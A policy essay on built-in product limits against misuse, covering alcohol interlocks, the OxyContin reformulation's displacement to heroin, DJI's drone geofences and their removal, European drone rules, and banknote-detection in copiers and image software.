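# Built-in limits on the misuse of physical products, and what they teach about safeguards for robots and driverless cars

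## What a built-in limit is and how to judge one

A built-in limit is a technical feature of a product that prevents or hinders a dangerous or unlawful use of it. One example is an interlock, a device that keeps a machine from working until the user meets some condition. A car with a breath-test interlock will not start until the driver gives a breath sample free of alcohol. *Should We Make Crime Impossible?* (Rich, 2013) notes that by 2013 every American state let a court or agency order one for a convicted drunk driver. Other examples are drones that stop at an airport boundary, photocopiers that will not reproduce banknotes, and handguns that fire only for their owner. Designers of driverless cars and robots now face the same choices about such limits. These machines are forms of embodied AI, which is AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine.

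A law against drunk driving threatens a penalty, a warning label on a bottle gives information, and a clause in a car rental contract lets the company claim damages afterwards. All three try to discourage drunk driving, but the driver can still turn the key. Rich distinguishes telling people that they "shouldn't" do something from arranging things so that they "can't". Drivers can still run a red light when a camera is there to catch them, but not when the car senses the light and brakes by itself.

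Rich's term "impossibility structure" is narrower than "built-in limit". It covers only measures that a government brings about, that aim to make an offence practically impossible, and that apply to everyone. An interlock in every new car counts, but one that a judge orders for a single offender does not. Built-in limits also include measures that a company introduces on its own initiative and measures that only make misuse harder.

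### The parts of a limit

Every limit has to sense something, such as location. Some golf carts, for example, use satellite positioning and cannot leave a set path. Their boundary is a geofence, a line on a digital map at which a vehicle, drone or robot stops, slows down or warns its operator. Other limits check who the user is, what content is going through the machine, or how fast the machine is moving. An automated driving system may check several things together, because its maker designs it for particular roads, speeds, weather and other conditions, known as its operational design domain.

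The limit then applies a rule to what it has sensed, and machines can apply some rules much better than others. A rule such as "no faster than 50" is easy to compute. Rich points out that most criminal prohibitions depend on what a person intended or on circumstances that no sensor measures well, so a device can only enforce an approximation. It will block some lawful acts, let some unlawful ones through, or both.

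The product may then warn the user, slow down, or prevent the action. A hard block prevents the action, unlike a warning that the user can dismiss. Some hard blocks have an override, a permitted way to set the limit aside, which sometimes requires the user to prove identity or authority.

Finally, limits differ in where they are enforced. A limit built into a mechanical part or a chip is difficult for the owner to alter, but the maker cannot easily correct it either. If the limit is in firmware, the software stored in a device that runs its hardware, updates can correct, tighten or remove it long after the sale. A limit in a phone app binds only the people who use that app. Enforcing the limit on the maker's servers prevents the owner from altering it, but requires a connection and a company that stays in business.

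### Who the limit has to stop

The person who misuses a product may be a stranger with no permission to use it, such as a thief or a child who finds a gun. It may also be a careless owner, who would not knowingly do harm but has not checked the map or noticed the speed, or an owner who is determined to misuse the product. A limit that works well against one of these people may do little about another. A steering column lock works against thieves but has no effect on how the owner drives. A warning may be enough for a careless owner, but a thief will ignore it.

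The determined owner is the hardest person to stop, because they have the product in their possession. They can work on it in private for as long as it takes, with any tools, and buy another if it breaks, whereas a thief in a car park has only minutes. The maker has to foresee every attempt, because an owner who finds one method that works can pass it on to people who have no skill of their own. Defeating a limit in a way its maker did not permit is called circumvention.

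Rich expects some people to get past any limit through luck, skill or determination, and thinks they are likely to be the most committed offenders. If officers have meanwhile been moved to other crimes, these most dangerous offenders may have little to fear from the police. Rich therefore argues that the act must stay a crime even after technology has made it nearly impossible.

### Three questions to ask of every case

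To judge how well a limit withstands people who want to get past it, we need to know how often they succeed, which people succeed, and how much harm follows. A count of successes is not enough, because a limit that a few experts can beat may still stop nearly everyone else.

One test of a built-in limit is whether users accept it. In the 1970s American regulators briefly required new cars to have an interlock that kept them from starting unless the driver wore a seat belt. The public objected so strongly that Congress took away the regulators' power to require one. Much of the resentment that limits provoke comes from wrongful refusal, which is when a limit blocks a lawful and harmless use. This can happen because the rule is too broad, the sensor misreads, or the device breaks down.

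Many of a limit's refusals can be wrongful even when it rarely makes errors, because most people who encounter it are doing nothing wrong. In a 2007 roadside survey that Rich cites, 2.2% of American drivers on weekend nights were over the legal alcohol limit. Suppose every car had a sensor that stopped all of them and wrongly stopped just 1% of other drivers. Out of 1,000 drivers, it would stop 22 drunk ones and about 10 others, so nearly a third of its refusals would be wrongful. That share would be higher on a weekday morning, when fewer drivers are drunk. A stricter threshold lets fewer drunk drivers through but blocks more drivers who are under the limit, and a looser one does the reverse.

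It also matters whether the law requires a limit or the maker chose it. Buyers can avoid a voluntary limit by choosing a rival product without one, while a legal requirement can cover every product of a kind. Rich compares this to window bars, which many homeowners might fit by choice but far more would fit under a mandate. The law can also work against limits, as it did when Congress acted against the seat-belt interlock.

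These questions leave out displacement, the movement of misuse to another product, place or method after a limit is introduced. Displacement can cancel the benefit of a limit that works exactly as intended. If only some cars have steering locks, a thief can take a car without one. If every car has a lock, the thief can no longer do that, but may find another way to steal cars or turn to a different crime. Rich notes that social scientists disagree about how much displacement happens in general. Measuring it requires looking at where misuse might move, as well as at the product with the limit. One of the clearest attempts to measure it concerns a pill.

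### Measuring displacement: the OxyContin reformulation

Purdue Pharma introduced OxyContin, a brand of the opioid painkiller oxycodone, in 1996. Each pill releases its dose over 12 hours if the patient swallows it whole. Crushing the original pill released the full dose at once, which made it attractive to misuse and especially dangerous. In April 2010 Purdue brought out a version that was hard to break, crush or dissolve, and in August it stopped shipping the old one to pharmacies. The new pill still relieved pain for patients who took it as prescribed, but it could not prevent anyone from swallowing too many.

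The change succeeded when judged by misuse of the product itself. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) reports that misuse of OxyContin, as measured by a national household survey, fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014. Some users found ways around the new barriers, but the effort was probably too much for most. Over the same years, deaths involving heroin, which acts on the body in a similar way, more than tripled.

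That coincidence does not prove that one caused the other, because states and the federal government were adopting many other opioid policies at the time. To separate the effects, Alpert and colleagues used the fact that OxyContin misuse had varied widely between states, from 0.26% of people aged 12 and over in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. The new pill should have mattered most where misuse had been highest. Their basic model was

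Y(s,t) = α(s) + γ(t) + δ(t) × M(s) + ε(s,t)

where Y is heroin deaths per 100,000 people in state s and year t, and M is the state's rate of OxyContin misuse before the change. The term α absorbs lasting differences between states, γ absorbs whatever happened nationwide in a given year, and ε is the unexplained remainder. The quantity of interest is δ, which shows how strongly earlier misuse predicts heroin deaths in each year, compared with 2009. If the new pill pushed people to heroin, δ should stay near zero until 2010 and then rise.

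Before the 2010 reformulation, heroin deaths had almost no relationship to OxyContin misuse. Afterwards, they climbed fastest in the states where misuse had been most common. Alpert and colleagues estimate that each percentage point by which the reformulation cut misuse led to 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. If that held nationwide, the reformulation would account for as much as 80% of the rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. If broader opioid policies were responsible, misuse of painkillers in general should have predicted the rise. They found that it did not, which points to OxyContin in particular.

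Evans, Lieber and Power (2019), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, reached a similar result by looking for abrupt changes in trends. Opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010 and heroin deaths began to climb the next month, with faster growth in places where heroin and opioids had been easier to get. They conclude that a heroin death replaced each opioid death that the new pill prevented. Alpert and colleagues likewise found no net change in total overdose deaths, although their estimates for prescription opioid deaths are much less precise than those for heroin. A medical review argued that the reformulation was not the main cause, since heroin use had begun to rise before 2010. Deaths had edged up from 2007, but that does not explain why the trend changed so sharply in 2010.

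The method suggests that a fair test of any built-in limit needs figures for the likely substitutes as well as the product, from before and after the change, and a comparison group that the limit affected less. Few products have records as good as death certificates. The size of the effect may also differ for other products, because dependence on opioids is an unusually powerful motive and heroin was a close substitute that was already on sale. Someone who wants an aerial photograph near an airport may give up. Evans and colleagues make their own warning conditional, writing that the benefits are "easily undone when readily available substitutes exist".

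Purdue was also the only legal maker of the pill, so no competitor could sell the old version, and only users were left to find substitutes. In other markets, suppliers find them too. When governments restricted particular ingredients of methamphetamine, producers switched to unregulated ones, and the effect on prices was brief. A limit on one company's drones or robots could lead both users and suppliers to find substitutes.

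### Should a product make an offence impossible?

Even a limit that worked perfectly and did not shift misuse elsewhere would face the principled objection that people should remain able to disobey. Rich presents both sides, using drunk driving as the test case.

Preventing misuse has clear advantages over punishing it. Crashes involving drunk drivers killed more than 10,000 people in the United States in 2009, almost a third of all road deaths, and police made over 1.4 million drunk-driving arrests the following year. A device that kept those drivers off the road would spare the victims, and it would also spare the drivers a conviction and their families the lost income and strain of a prison term. Rich also argues that such a device would be fairer. Police choose whom to stop and prosecutors choose whom to charge, and race or personal dislike can influence both choices, whereas a device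 in every car treats all drivers alike. If it rarely errs, it is also less of a nuisance to sober drivers than a typical sobriety checkpoint, where police arrest about one in every hundred drivers they stop.

On the other side, Rich observes that people have often changed bad laws by breaking them. Virginia's ban on interracial marriage ended in 1967 because Mildred and Richard Loving had married anyway and then challenged their convictions. If the state had been able to make the marriage impossible, they would have had no convictions to challenge. Prosecutions are also public, so people can see how a law is applied and object to it. A built-in limit operates out of sight, and the people it affects may not know that the government removed an option, or that the option ever existed.

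Built-in limits also reduce privacy. To tell lawful from unlawful use, a device has to measure both, so it gathers information about people who never break the law. Deleting the data at once would protect them best, but Rich favours keeping a record under strict controls because a driver whom the device has wrongly refused needs it to prove the mistake.

Other legal scholars argue that built-in limits can reduce human agency itself. Lucy (2024), in *Legal Regulation, Technological Management and the Future of Human Agency*, contrasts law with "technological management", the legal scholar Roger Brownsword's term for designing products, places and processes to make certain actions impossible. Law depends on people being able to understand a rule, think about it and adjust what they do, whereas technological management need not. Lucy accepts that fences, safes and vehicle immobilisers have always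 worked this way, but argues that networked devices could spread the method almost everywhere and reduce human agency overall.

Ződi and Bódig (2025), in *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*, agree that a rule guides people only while they can still break it. But they are less alarmed, and expect law and code to keep working together as the balance between them shifts.

The weight these objections deserve depends on the offence and the person. The argument from unjust laws is strong when people dispute whether a law is just, and Rich concedes that drunk driving is hardly such a case. A lock that stops a thief takes no freedom from the owner, who probably wanted it, and a warning with an override leaves a careless owner free to decide. The loss of freedom falls mainly on an owner determined to misuse the product, who is also most likely to get past the limit. According to Elon University's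 *Michael Rich publishes op-ed in The New York Times*, Rich would accept perfect prevention of strict-liability crimes, which require no guilty intent, but regards it as a threat to freedom of thought for most other offences.

Emergencies are harder to settle. Rich imagines a husband who is over the limit when his wife goes into labour, with nobody else there to drive her to hospital. An override would let him take her, but drivers whose judgement is impaired by alcohol could also use it on any night, and Rich expects them to do so far more often than people in real need. If the override alerted the police, it would create work for officers, and a sober driver who used it because the device was faulty would face an awkward roadside interview. Rich leans against including an override but admits that the arguments are not conclusive.

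## Drones that would not enter no-fly zones

In 2013, DJI, the Chinese company that makes the best-selling small drones, introduced a built-in limit on where they could fly. It extended the limit in 2015 and began to replace its hard blocks with warnings in 2024. Users could override most of the blocks, which allowed for emergencies and other good reasons to fly, but they had to do more to unlock more sensitive places.

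The main danger was that a drone would collide with an aircraft carrying people. In *Evaluating Small UAS Operations and National Airspace System Interference Using AeroScope*, Wallace, Kiernan and colleagues (2019) cite figures from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Aircraft crews reported an average of 147 drone sightings a month in 2016 and 188 a month in the first nine months of 2017. In 158 of the 921 sightings in an earlier count, from December 2013 to September 2015, the drone and the aircraft came within 200 feet (60 metres) of each other.

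Anyone could buy a drone and fly it the same day, so many of the people flying near airports were probably careless owners who had never looked at an aviation map. DJI was well placed to reach them because it had about 72% of the market for small drones, according to a 2017 estimate.

### How the geofence worked

A DJI drone found its position by satellite, and its software compared that position with a map of zones. If the drone was in or near a zone, the app warned the pilot. What happened next depended on which of four types the zone was, as of 2018. Wallace and colleagues describe the types as follows.

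| Zone | What the drone did | How the user could go on |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Flew normally while the app showed a message | No override needed |
| Enhanced warning | Would not fly until the user responded | Override the limit in the app |
| Authorisation | Would not fly | Override the limit with a verified DJI account |
| Restricted | Would not fly | Ask DJI to unlock the zone |

Around each airport, the drone could not take off or fly within an inner circle whose size varied with the size of the airport. In a mile-wide ring outside that circle, it could fly only below a ceiling that started at 66 feet (20 metres) and sloped upwards at 15 degrees. A quarter of a mile out, the ceiling was already above 400 feet (about 120 metres), the general legal maximum for small drones in the United States, so over most of its width the ring stopped only pilots who were already flying too high.

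DJI added to the system in response to incidents. After a drone crashed at the White House in January 2015, the company disabled flights over the capital (Fortune, *Drone maker disables flights over Washington D.C. after White House crash*, 2015). That August, the Department of Homeland Security issued an alert because drones had flown close to airliners at New York's John F. Kennedy Airport three days in a row.

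The largest extension came in November 2015. *Why Your Drone Can't Fly Near Airports Anymore* (Leswing, 2015) reports that DJI added temporary restrictions, such as those over forest fires and stadium events, using data from the startup AirMap. The same update let users unlock some zones for themselves by registering with DJI using a phone number and credit card. Airline staff, for example, might do this to inspect the airline's own planes with a drone. DJI described the update as mandatory and released it for the United States and Europe from December.

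DJI knew from registration who the user was, but not whether an aviation authority had approved the flight. A careless pilot would at least learn that the place was sensitive, and someone planning harm would have to give DJI a name. Restricted zones were the only ones where DJI's staff reviewed each request before unlocking the drone.

No law required drone makers to do this. Senator Chuck Schumer had introduced a bill in 2015 to require geofencing in every drone sold in the United States, but it stalled. A lawyer who advised drone companies told Leswing that the industry was responding to calls from regulators and might "hold off on draconian legislation" by acting first. DJI's competitor 3D Robotics introduced a geofence in the same week as DJI's update, while smaller companies supported the idea without fully adopting it. Buyers who disliked the limit could therefore choose another brand,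 and DJI could withdraw it.

Determined users, including combatants in wars, have flown drones without the manufacturers' built-in limits. Airports would learn more from how those limits affected other users.

### What a sensor in Tampa recorded

Wallace and colleagues studied how ordinary pilots behaved around the four types of zone in Tampa, Florida, in 2018. They used an AeroScope, a DJI receiver that picks up the radio link between a DJI drone and its controller and records where both are. It stood on top of a commercial building for 19 days, from 18 February to 2 March and from 23 to 28 March. The researchers flew no drones themselves, so the data show what people in the area chose to do.

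The AeroScope made 320 logs. The researchers discarded 50 that had no location and 12 made while the company that owned the device had taken it elsewhere for a demonstration. That left 258 detections of 77 different drones. None was in a restricted zone and 2 were in authorisation zones. Half, or 129, were in enhanced warning zones, and 227, or 88%, were in at least one warning zone. Some detections are counted more than once because the zones overlapped.

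The study concludes that geofences are "only effective if they impose some level of restriction upon the flight". The pattern fits that conclusion but could have other causes.

The study did not compare Tampa with the city before the geofences, or with a similar city that had none. Restricted zones cover places such as the inner part of an airport, where few hobbyists may want to fly anyway. If 1% of drone owners would have flown in a restricted zone during those weeks without the blocks, the chance of seeing none among 77 drones would still be 0.99 to the power of 77, or about 46%. At 5%, it would be about 2%. The study is therefore good evidence that the blocks, or something else, kept a large number of people out. But it cannot show whether the blocks stopped a small number, and even one drone on a runway approach is a serious hazard.

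The evidence that warnings fail has a similar weakness. Wallace and colleagues infer that half of the pilots acknowledged an enhanced warning and carried on. But the AeroScope recorded only where the drones were, not what their pilots read or tapped. A pilot who saw the message and drove somewhere else to fly would not appear in the zone's records. They also do not report what share of flights would have taken place in warning zones without any warnings, which could be high in a city with several airports and heliports.

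Half of the detections may not represent half of the pilots, because one drone could produce many detections, and a single flight could produce several if a building interrupted the signal. In 50 of the 258 logs the maximum recorded height was zero, so some of those drones may never have left the ground.

Under the study's definitions, the enhanced warning zones did restrict flight, because the drone would not fly until the user overrode the limit. Unlike in authorisation zones, the user could do this without a verified account. The results may therefore be better evidence about overrides than about restrictions in general. An override that takes a tap on a screen probably stops few people, while one that requires them to identify themselves may stop more. This is a plausible guess, because there were only two detections in authorisation zones and there is no record of how many people wanted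 to fly there.

The AeroScope could detect only DJI drones, so the study could not show whether people had bought other brands to avoid the geofence.

The data show how much hazardous flying the geofence did not prevent. Forty-seven flights went above 400 feet and 42 took place outside the permitted daylight hours, although some of those pilots may have had special permission. DJI's software enforced neither rule. It generally capped height at 1,640 feet, and the highest drone in the data reached 1,606.

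Even drones below 400 feet could be in the way of an aircraft. The researchers found a cluster of drone activity 1.4 miles from a runway at Peter O. Knight Airport, directly under a landing path. An aircraft descending at the standard angle of 3 degrees would be about 387 feet up at that point (1.4 miles × tan 3°). The AeroScope had detected drones there between 300 and 400 feet 17 times. It also made 12 detections near three heliports in downtown Tampa. DJI had set only warning zones around these heliports, each a tenth of a mile in radius, and the zones were not always centred on the landing pads.

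In a later study at Daytona Beach, some of the same researchers compared drone flights with official permissions, which pilots could by then get through the FAA's automated system for controlled airspace, the Low Altitude Authorization and Notification Capability (LAANC). Embry-Riddle's *Most Drones in Controlled Airspace Lack FAA Approval* reports that they detected 271 flights by DJI drones near the airport over 30 days in 2019, and that only 19 (7%) had approval. About a third were flying too high. DJI's hard blocks were still active, but they covered a much smaller area than the airspace where pilots needed permission, and outside them compliance depended on the pilot.

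### Why DJI removed the blocks

DJI began replacing its hard blocks with warnings in January 2024, starting in the United Kingdom and several EU countries, including Belgium, Germany and France. Former restricted zones became enhanced warning zones, which a pilot could enter after dismissing an alert. Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg followed in June, and DJI then announced that the United States would follow on 13 January 2025 and the remaining EU countries in the same month. DroneDJ's *DJI’s global drone geofencing update puts pilots in charge* reports that the company extended the change to the rest of the world from 17 November 2025. Farm drones were due to follow from December, and DJI planned to close its unlocking service by early 2026. Because the limit was in software, DJI could remove it from drones it had already sold, just as it had tightened it in 2015.

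In a post a few days after the American announcement, DJI defended the decision by arguing that aviation regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight, so the operator should also decide whether to fly. Adam Welsh of DJI made the same point by comparing drones with light aircraft, saying that a Cessna does not stop its pilot from entering restricted airspace, according to the drone news site DroneXL (2025). The comparison is weakened by the fact that a Cessna pilot has had to train and qualify, while many drone owners have not.

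DJI's second reason was Remote ID, a system in which a drone broadcasts its identity and location by radio, like a digital number plate. Police with a suitable receiver can trace the operator of a drone that is breaking the rules. This gives pilots a reason to comply, but it does not stop a flight. The American requirement also exempts drones under 0.55 pounds (250 grams), according to C-UAS Hub, a site about defences against drones.

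The third reason was wrongful refusal. A pilot could get instant approval from the FAA through LAANC and still have to apply to DJI, wait for someone to review the request and then install an unlocking licence. DroneDJ reports that this could take hours or days. DJI said such delays were unacceptable for public safety agencies doing life-saving work. It is unknown whether any delay led to a death. According to DroneXL, DJI had no documented case of one, although it had recorded more than 1,000 rescues with drones since 2013.

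Finally, DJI's map often differed from the legal boundaries. The company based its airport zones on an international standard, so they did not always match the FAA's official airspace. A drone might therefore block a legal flight or allow one that needed permission.

The mismatch was a good reason to replace the map, but DJI could have adopted the official map and kept the blocks. In principle, it could also have connected its unlocking service to LAANC so that approved pilots did not have to wait. DJI's case for removing the blocks therefore rests mainly on its view that the pilot should make the decision.

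DJI also said the system had "always been an educational - not an enforcement - tool". That is hard to reconcile with its 2015 statement that a drone would by default not fly into or take off from sensitive places, since this meant the system enforced a rule on pilots in restricted zones.

Users were divided over the removal. DroneXL (2025) recalled in another article that the blocks had been controversial among pilots from the start, but an American pilot writing for Digital Camera World said the removal was adding to their fears. DroneDJ reports that the European change passed without controversy, while many people in the United States suspected retaliation against the government. Moore points out in *DJI replaces geofences with advisories* that the announcement came ten days after the Commerce Department had taken a step towards banning DJI drones. DJI denied any connection and said it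 had planned the change months earlier. The earlier rollout in Europe supports its account.

Brendan Schulman, formerly DJI's vice president for policy and legal affairs, criticized the change. He noted that the company was dropping automatic geofencing almost exactly ten years after the White House crash and replacing it with warnings that users could ignore. He said there was "substantial evidence over the years" that the feature had contributed significantly to aviation safety. He does not identify that evidence in the comment as C-UAS Hub reports it.

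In January 2025, days before the American change, a DJI drone hit an aircraft that was fighting a wildfire near Los Angeles and put it temporarily out of service. The collision made the timing of the change look worse, but the change cannot have caused it, because the hard blocks were still active in the United States. The FAA had closed the airspace around two major fires to other aircraft, but Moore reports that the firefighting plane's route that day appears to have been outside the closed area. If so, a geofence that followed the official boundary perfectly would not have stopped the drone.

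The drone pilot still broke the law, because interfering with firefighting aircraft is an offence whether or not the airspace is closed. A person can understand that rule, but a geofence can only enforce the boundary on its map. DroneDJ reports that the pilot later received 14 days in federal prison, 30 days of home detention and a fine of $156,000.

### Identification instead of blocking

DJI could decide alone to drop its hard blocks because regulators had never required them. Jalopnik's *DJI Will No Longer Stop You From Flying Your Drone Over Airports* notes that the FAA does not require manufacturers to lock drones out of no-fly zones, even around airports and the White House. The agency has relied on Remote ID, approvals through LAANC and training.

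European rules add "geo-awareness", which means that operators must have up-to-date information about restrictions where they intend to fly. The pilot must then comply with those restrictions. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) writes the technical rules, but each country draws its own zones and publishes them as a digital map. Since January 2026, DJI's drones with a European class label have used only these official maps, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA and DJI collaborate to improve awareness*.

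Using official data removes one source of wrongful warnings, but the pilot must still check that the map is current. Luxembourg's aviation authority, the DAC, tells pilots in *New National Regulatory Framework for Drone Use* that only its own zones have legal force and that a manufacturer's zones may differ. At the end of 2025, Luxembourg also introduced criminal penalties for breaking drone rules.

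Unlike a hard block, identification does not delay a rescue team or require a regulator to foresee every lawful reason for flying near an airport. But it works only if somebody is watching, can find the operator and is willing to act, and it works best against people who have something to lose by being caught. Stopping a careless pilot who does not know that a restriction exists depends mostly on the on-screen warning, which is the part that performed worst in Tampa.

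### The European proposals of 2026

Europe began to reconsider this approach after a series of drone sightings in late 2025. DroneXL (2026) reports that Munich Airport shut twice in two days, Copenhagen and Oslo airports closed for hours, and Belgian airports closed repeatedly in November. The European Commission responded on 11 February 2026 with its *Action Plan on Drone and Counter Drone Security* (2026).

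The plan included a "Drone Security Package", due by the third quarter of 2026. It would require operators of all drones above 100 grams to register and the drones to broadcast Remote ID, lowering the general threshold for both from 250 grams. Drones would also not take off until the user had entered an operator identification number, a hard block that depends on who is flying rather than where.

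The Commission was more cautious about geofencing. It said it would assess the technical conditions for functions that could stop "compliant drones from unintentionally entering" sensitive areas, and it set 2027 as the date for technical requirements. That wording refers to careless use, and the plan treats deliberate misuse as a separate problem. The Commission noted that even basic shop-bought drones can reach strategic sites with little effort, and it proposed better detection and countermeasures against deliberate misuse.

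EASA circulated a first draft of the new rules to industry by June and published its proposals on 18 September 2026, just before the Commission's deadline. *Réglementation européenne* (Fred, 2026), an article for the French drone site Helicomicro, lists the main changes. The proposals keep the 100-gram threshold for registration and Remote ID. Authorities would also check operators' identities before registering them, for example through an electronic identity card or a bank, to stop people using false names.

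The proposals would loosen one limit. Drones in the lightest European class have had a fixed maximum height of 120 metres above the take-off point. Manufacturers could now let the pilot choose a different maximum, as long as the drone clearly shows its height. The pilot would remain responsible for obeying the legal limit. DJI made a similar change when it turned its restricted zones into warnings.

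According to DroneXL, the package's first changes could take effect from mid-2028, and the whole framework will not be fully operational before 2031. Drones that had been on sale for at least 12 months before the rules took effect could continue to fly without the new equipment, so older models would remain outside the system for years. Other parts of the action plan have also moved slowly. The Commission had promised that by the second quarter of 2026 it would open a call for projects to detect drones through mobile phone networks, but it opened the call only in November, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes mobile networks to counter growing security threats from drones* (2026).

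DroneXL's main objection to the take-off block is that a hostile operator will not register and enter a valid number, so the rule would mostly build a database of law-abiding hobbyists. This is a strong argument against presenting the package as an answer to sabotage, but it is less persuasive for careless owners, who would have to register and take a short theory course before flying. DroneXL also acknowledges that the database would let authorities tell compliant operators from the rest, which could help police concentrate on unidentified drones.

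Another difficulty is displacement, which manufacturers may cause by designing drones to fall outside the rules. When Japan exempted drones under 200 grams from its aviation law, DJI released a Japanese version of its Mavic Mini with a smaller battery, cutting the weight from 249 grams to 199. A DJI representative confirmed that the company had made it to get below the threshold. Europe's 100-gram threshold could encourage even lighter drones. EASA does anticipate displacement to home-built drones, and its proposals would require Remote ID on many of those as well.

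Britain has already lowered its own weight threshold. Since 1 January 2026, people flying drones of 100 grams or more have had to register and pass an online theory test. The change brought an estimated half a million more pilots under the rules. DroneXL asserts that British skies did not become measurably safer, but it wrote this less than six months after the change and gave no figures.

### Incursions since the blocks were lifted

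There is little evidence on whether removing the blocks led to more dangerous flights. In January 2025 DJI said that the European change had brought "no evidence of increased risk", but it published no data with that statement. The claim means little if nobody has collected the figures needed to detect an increase.

Drones have continued to disrupt airports. Sightings brought Luxembourg's airport to a standstill twice within a few days in September 2026, and the aviation authority is working on tougher penalties, according to Tageblatt's *Zivilluftfahrtbehörde plant härtere Strafen für Drohnenpiloten* (2026). *Mehr meldepflichtige Drohnensichtungen in MV registriert* reports that reportable sightings have been rising in the German state of Mecklenburg-Vorpommern. DJI removed its hard blocks in both places in 2024.

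Neither case shows that the change was responsible. A sighting rarely reveals the drone's brand, and DroneXL says that many of the European reports in 2025 were of planes or stars. Police and the public have also been paying more attention, which produces more reports even if the number of drones stays the same. In the United States, sightings rose between 2016 and 2017 while the blocks were fully active, so an increase after their removal could be part of an older trend. If hostile states were behind some of the flights, as European officials suspect, a limit in DJI's software would probably not have stopped them.

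A better test is possible because DJI removed the blocks at different times in different countries. Researchers could compare Germany, which lost them in January 2024, with EU countries that kept them for another year, much as Alpert and colleagues compared American states before and after OxyContin changed. They would need detections from radio sensors, not just sightings, and could use other brands as a further comparison, since DJI's decision did not affect those directly. More simply, they could put a sensor back on a roof in Tampa. The first one recorded no flights in restricted zones, so even a handful there now would suggest that the blocks had kept some drones out.

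Official records should improve, because in July 2026 the EU added drone occurrences to its list of aviation incidents that organisations must report (EASA, 2026). But DJI had begun removing the blocks in Europe more than two years earlier, so the new reports won't provide a baseline from before the removal.

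## Copiers and printers that refuse to reproduce banknotes

Copiers, printers and image software that refuse to reproduce banknotes look for a signal that central banks build into the design of the notes. If they find it in an image, they refuse the job. They do not need a map, unlike DJI's geofence, which sometimes blocked legal flights because the company's map differed from the official boundaries.

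Central banks wanted such a limit because counterfeiting had become much easier. For hundreds of years, counterfeiting took artistic skill and costly equipment, so most counterfeiters were organised criminals whose large operations gave police several chances to catch them. From the 1980s, according to the National Research Council's *A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes* (2007), cheap equipment and graphics software let ordinary people occasionally make a few notes at home, and police could hardly track them.

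Forged notes do not have to be good to be profitable. Thompson (2004) explained in *Security clampdown on the home PC banknote forgers* that a criminal could use a fake £20 note to buy a £2 rail ticket from a machine and get £18 in genuine change.

### How a machine recognises a banknote

In the older method, colour copiers check each scanned page for a small pattern printed in the banknote's design. By January 2004, most colour copiers would not copy modern banknotes, according to a statement from the software company Adobe reported in *Adobe clarifies counterfeit deterrence stance* (Alberts, 2004).

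The newer method is the Counterfeit Deterrence System (CDS), which works in image software and in devices such as printers. It uses a digital watermark, a set of slight variations in the artwork that people do not notice but software can detect. The American company Digimarc supplies the watermark technology. Mitchell's *Digimarc CDS Contract Extended* reports that the company's contract with the central banks runs to the end of 2029.

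Users see different results depending on the product. A copier may refuse to make the copy or may produce a blank sheet. Thompson reported that some printers printed only the first inch or so of the note, then the address of a website about the rules for reproducing money. Image software displays a message that the program does not support unauthorised processing of banknote designs and refers the user to the same website. According to Adobe's *Photoshop and CDS*, Photoshop will not open a detailed image of a banknote.

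These are hard blocks that users cannot override by proving who they are, as drone pilots could with DJI. The detector recognizes banknotes but has no information about the user's purpose, so it stops a designer illustrating an article about inflation as well as a counterfeiter. Anyone with a lawful reason to reproduce a note has to get an image from the central bank instead.

### How central banks and manufacturers agreed on it

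The central banks of the G10 countries began studying the threat from colour copiers and scanners in the early 1990s. In May 2000 their governors authorised the development of a system to combat counterfeiting by personal computer, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *Central banks and technology industry join to combat banknote counterfeiting*.

*Making money*, an early report on the project by Fraud Intelligence, noted that the central banks were already seeking support from hardware and software companies. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (CBCDG) is responsible for the project. It had 27 member central banks and note-printing authorities in 2004 and now has 36, according to the CBCDG.

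The central banks gave manufacturers the detection code for free but did not explain how it worked, so manufacturers had to build a component into their products that they could not fully inspect. The banks also kept the list of adopters secret. Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004) reports that a US Federal Reserve spokeswoman declined to say how many companies used the code, citing confidentiality agreements.

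The public learned of the detector by accident in January 2004, when Adobe admitted that its new Photoshop CS contained it. A customer had complained in an online forum that the program behaved strangely when opening an image of a $20 bill. Adobe had kept quiet at the request of the central banks, according to CRN's *Adobe Quietly Incorporated Government-Developed Anti-counterfeit Measures*. The BIS announced the system two months later and said that several leading manufacturers had adopted it voluntarily.

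Manufacturers had reasons to agree. Thompson reported that Adobe acted after several counterfeiting gangs had used Photoshop to improve their images, which was bad publicity. The code was also free, and Adobe said it slowed the program by only a fraction of a second. Few customers would ever notice the detector, so a company that added it was unlikely to lose many of them to a rival that had not.

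The European Central Bank (ECB) wanted to close the gaps that voluntary adoption had left. Its *Euro banknotes* (2004) announced a public consultation on an EU law that would make manufacturers and importers include the detector in PC hardware and software. Thompson had reported in June that the measure would be drafted into EU legislation by the end of the year. *Veiligheidsnormen voor beeldbewerking bij scans van bankbiljetten* (Schmid, 2004), a written question from a member of the European Parliament, asked the European Commission whether it intended to make the system compulsory.

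No such law appears to have followed. The ECB's *Annual Report 2004* (2005) describes the bank's work on counterfeit deterrence without mentioning one. The CBCDG's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which must be later than the 2004 announcement because it lists 32 members, still describes adoption as voluntary and says that several countries are considering legislation, procurement preferences and import restrictions.

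Voluntary adoption avoided a problem that a legal requirement would have created for open-source software. Anyone can read and change an open-source program's code, so its developers could not easily include a detector whose workings the central banks wanted to keep secret. A strict law might have forced the central banks to reveal those workings or the developers to close their code.

### Complaints from designers

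After Adobe's admission, many customers complained on its message boards. Stephen Burns, president of a Photoshop users' group in San Diego, told the Associated Press that artists did not like limits on what they could do with their tools. He thought governments should enforce the law themselves, without involving commercial software. Other customers feared that Adobe would next block copyrighted or adult images.

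The designers had a fair complaint about wrongful refusal, because laws on reproducing banknotes differ between countries and a single detector cannot follow them all. Thompson noted that the United States allowed artistic reproductions much larger or smaller than the real note, while Britain made it an offence to reproduce any part of a Bank of England note at any scale. Photoshop could therefore block a project in New York that was lawful there but would have been an offence in London.

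In response, the BIS said that wherever the technology restricted copying, the central bank or another authority would supply images for lawful uses under its own rules. This meets most of the practical need, but designers have to arrange to get images they could otherwise copy themselves. It also gives the issuer of the currency some control over how people depict it, which could matter to an artist whose work criticises the central bank.

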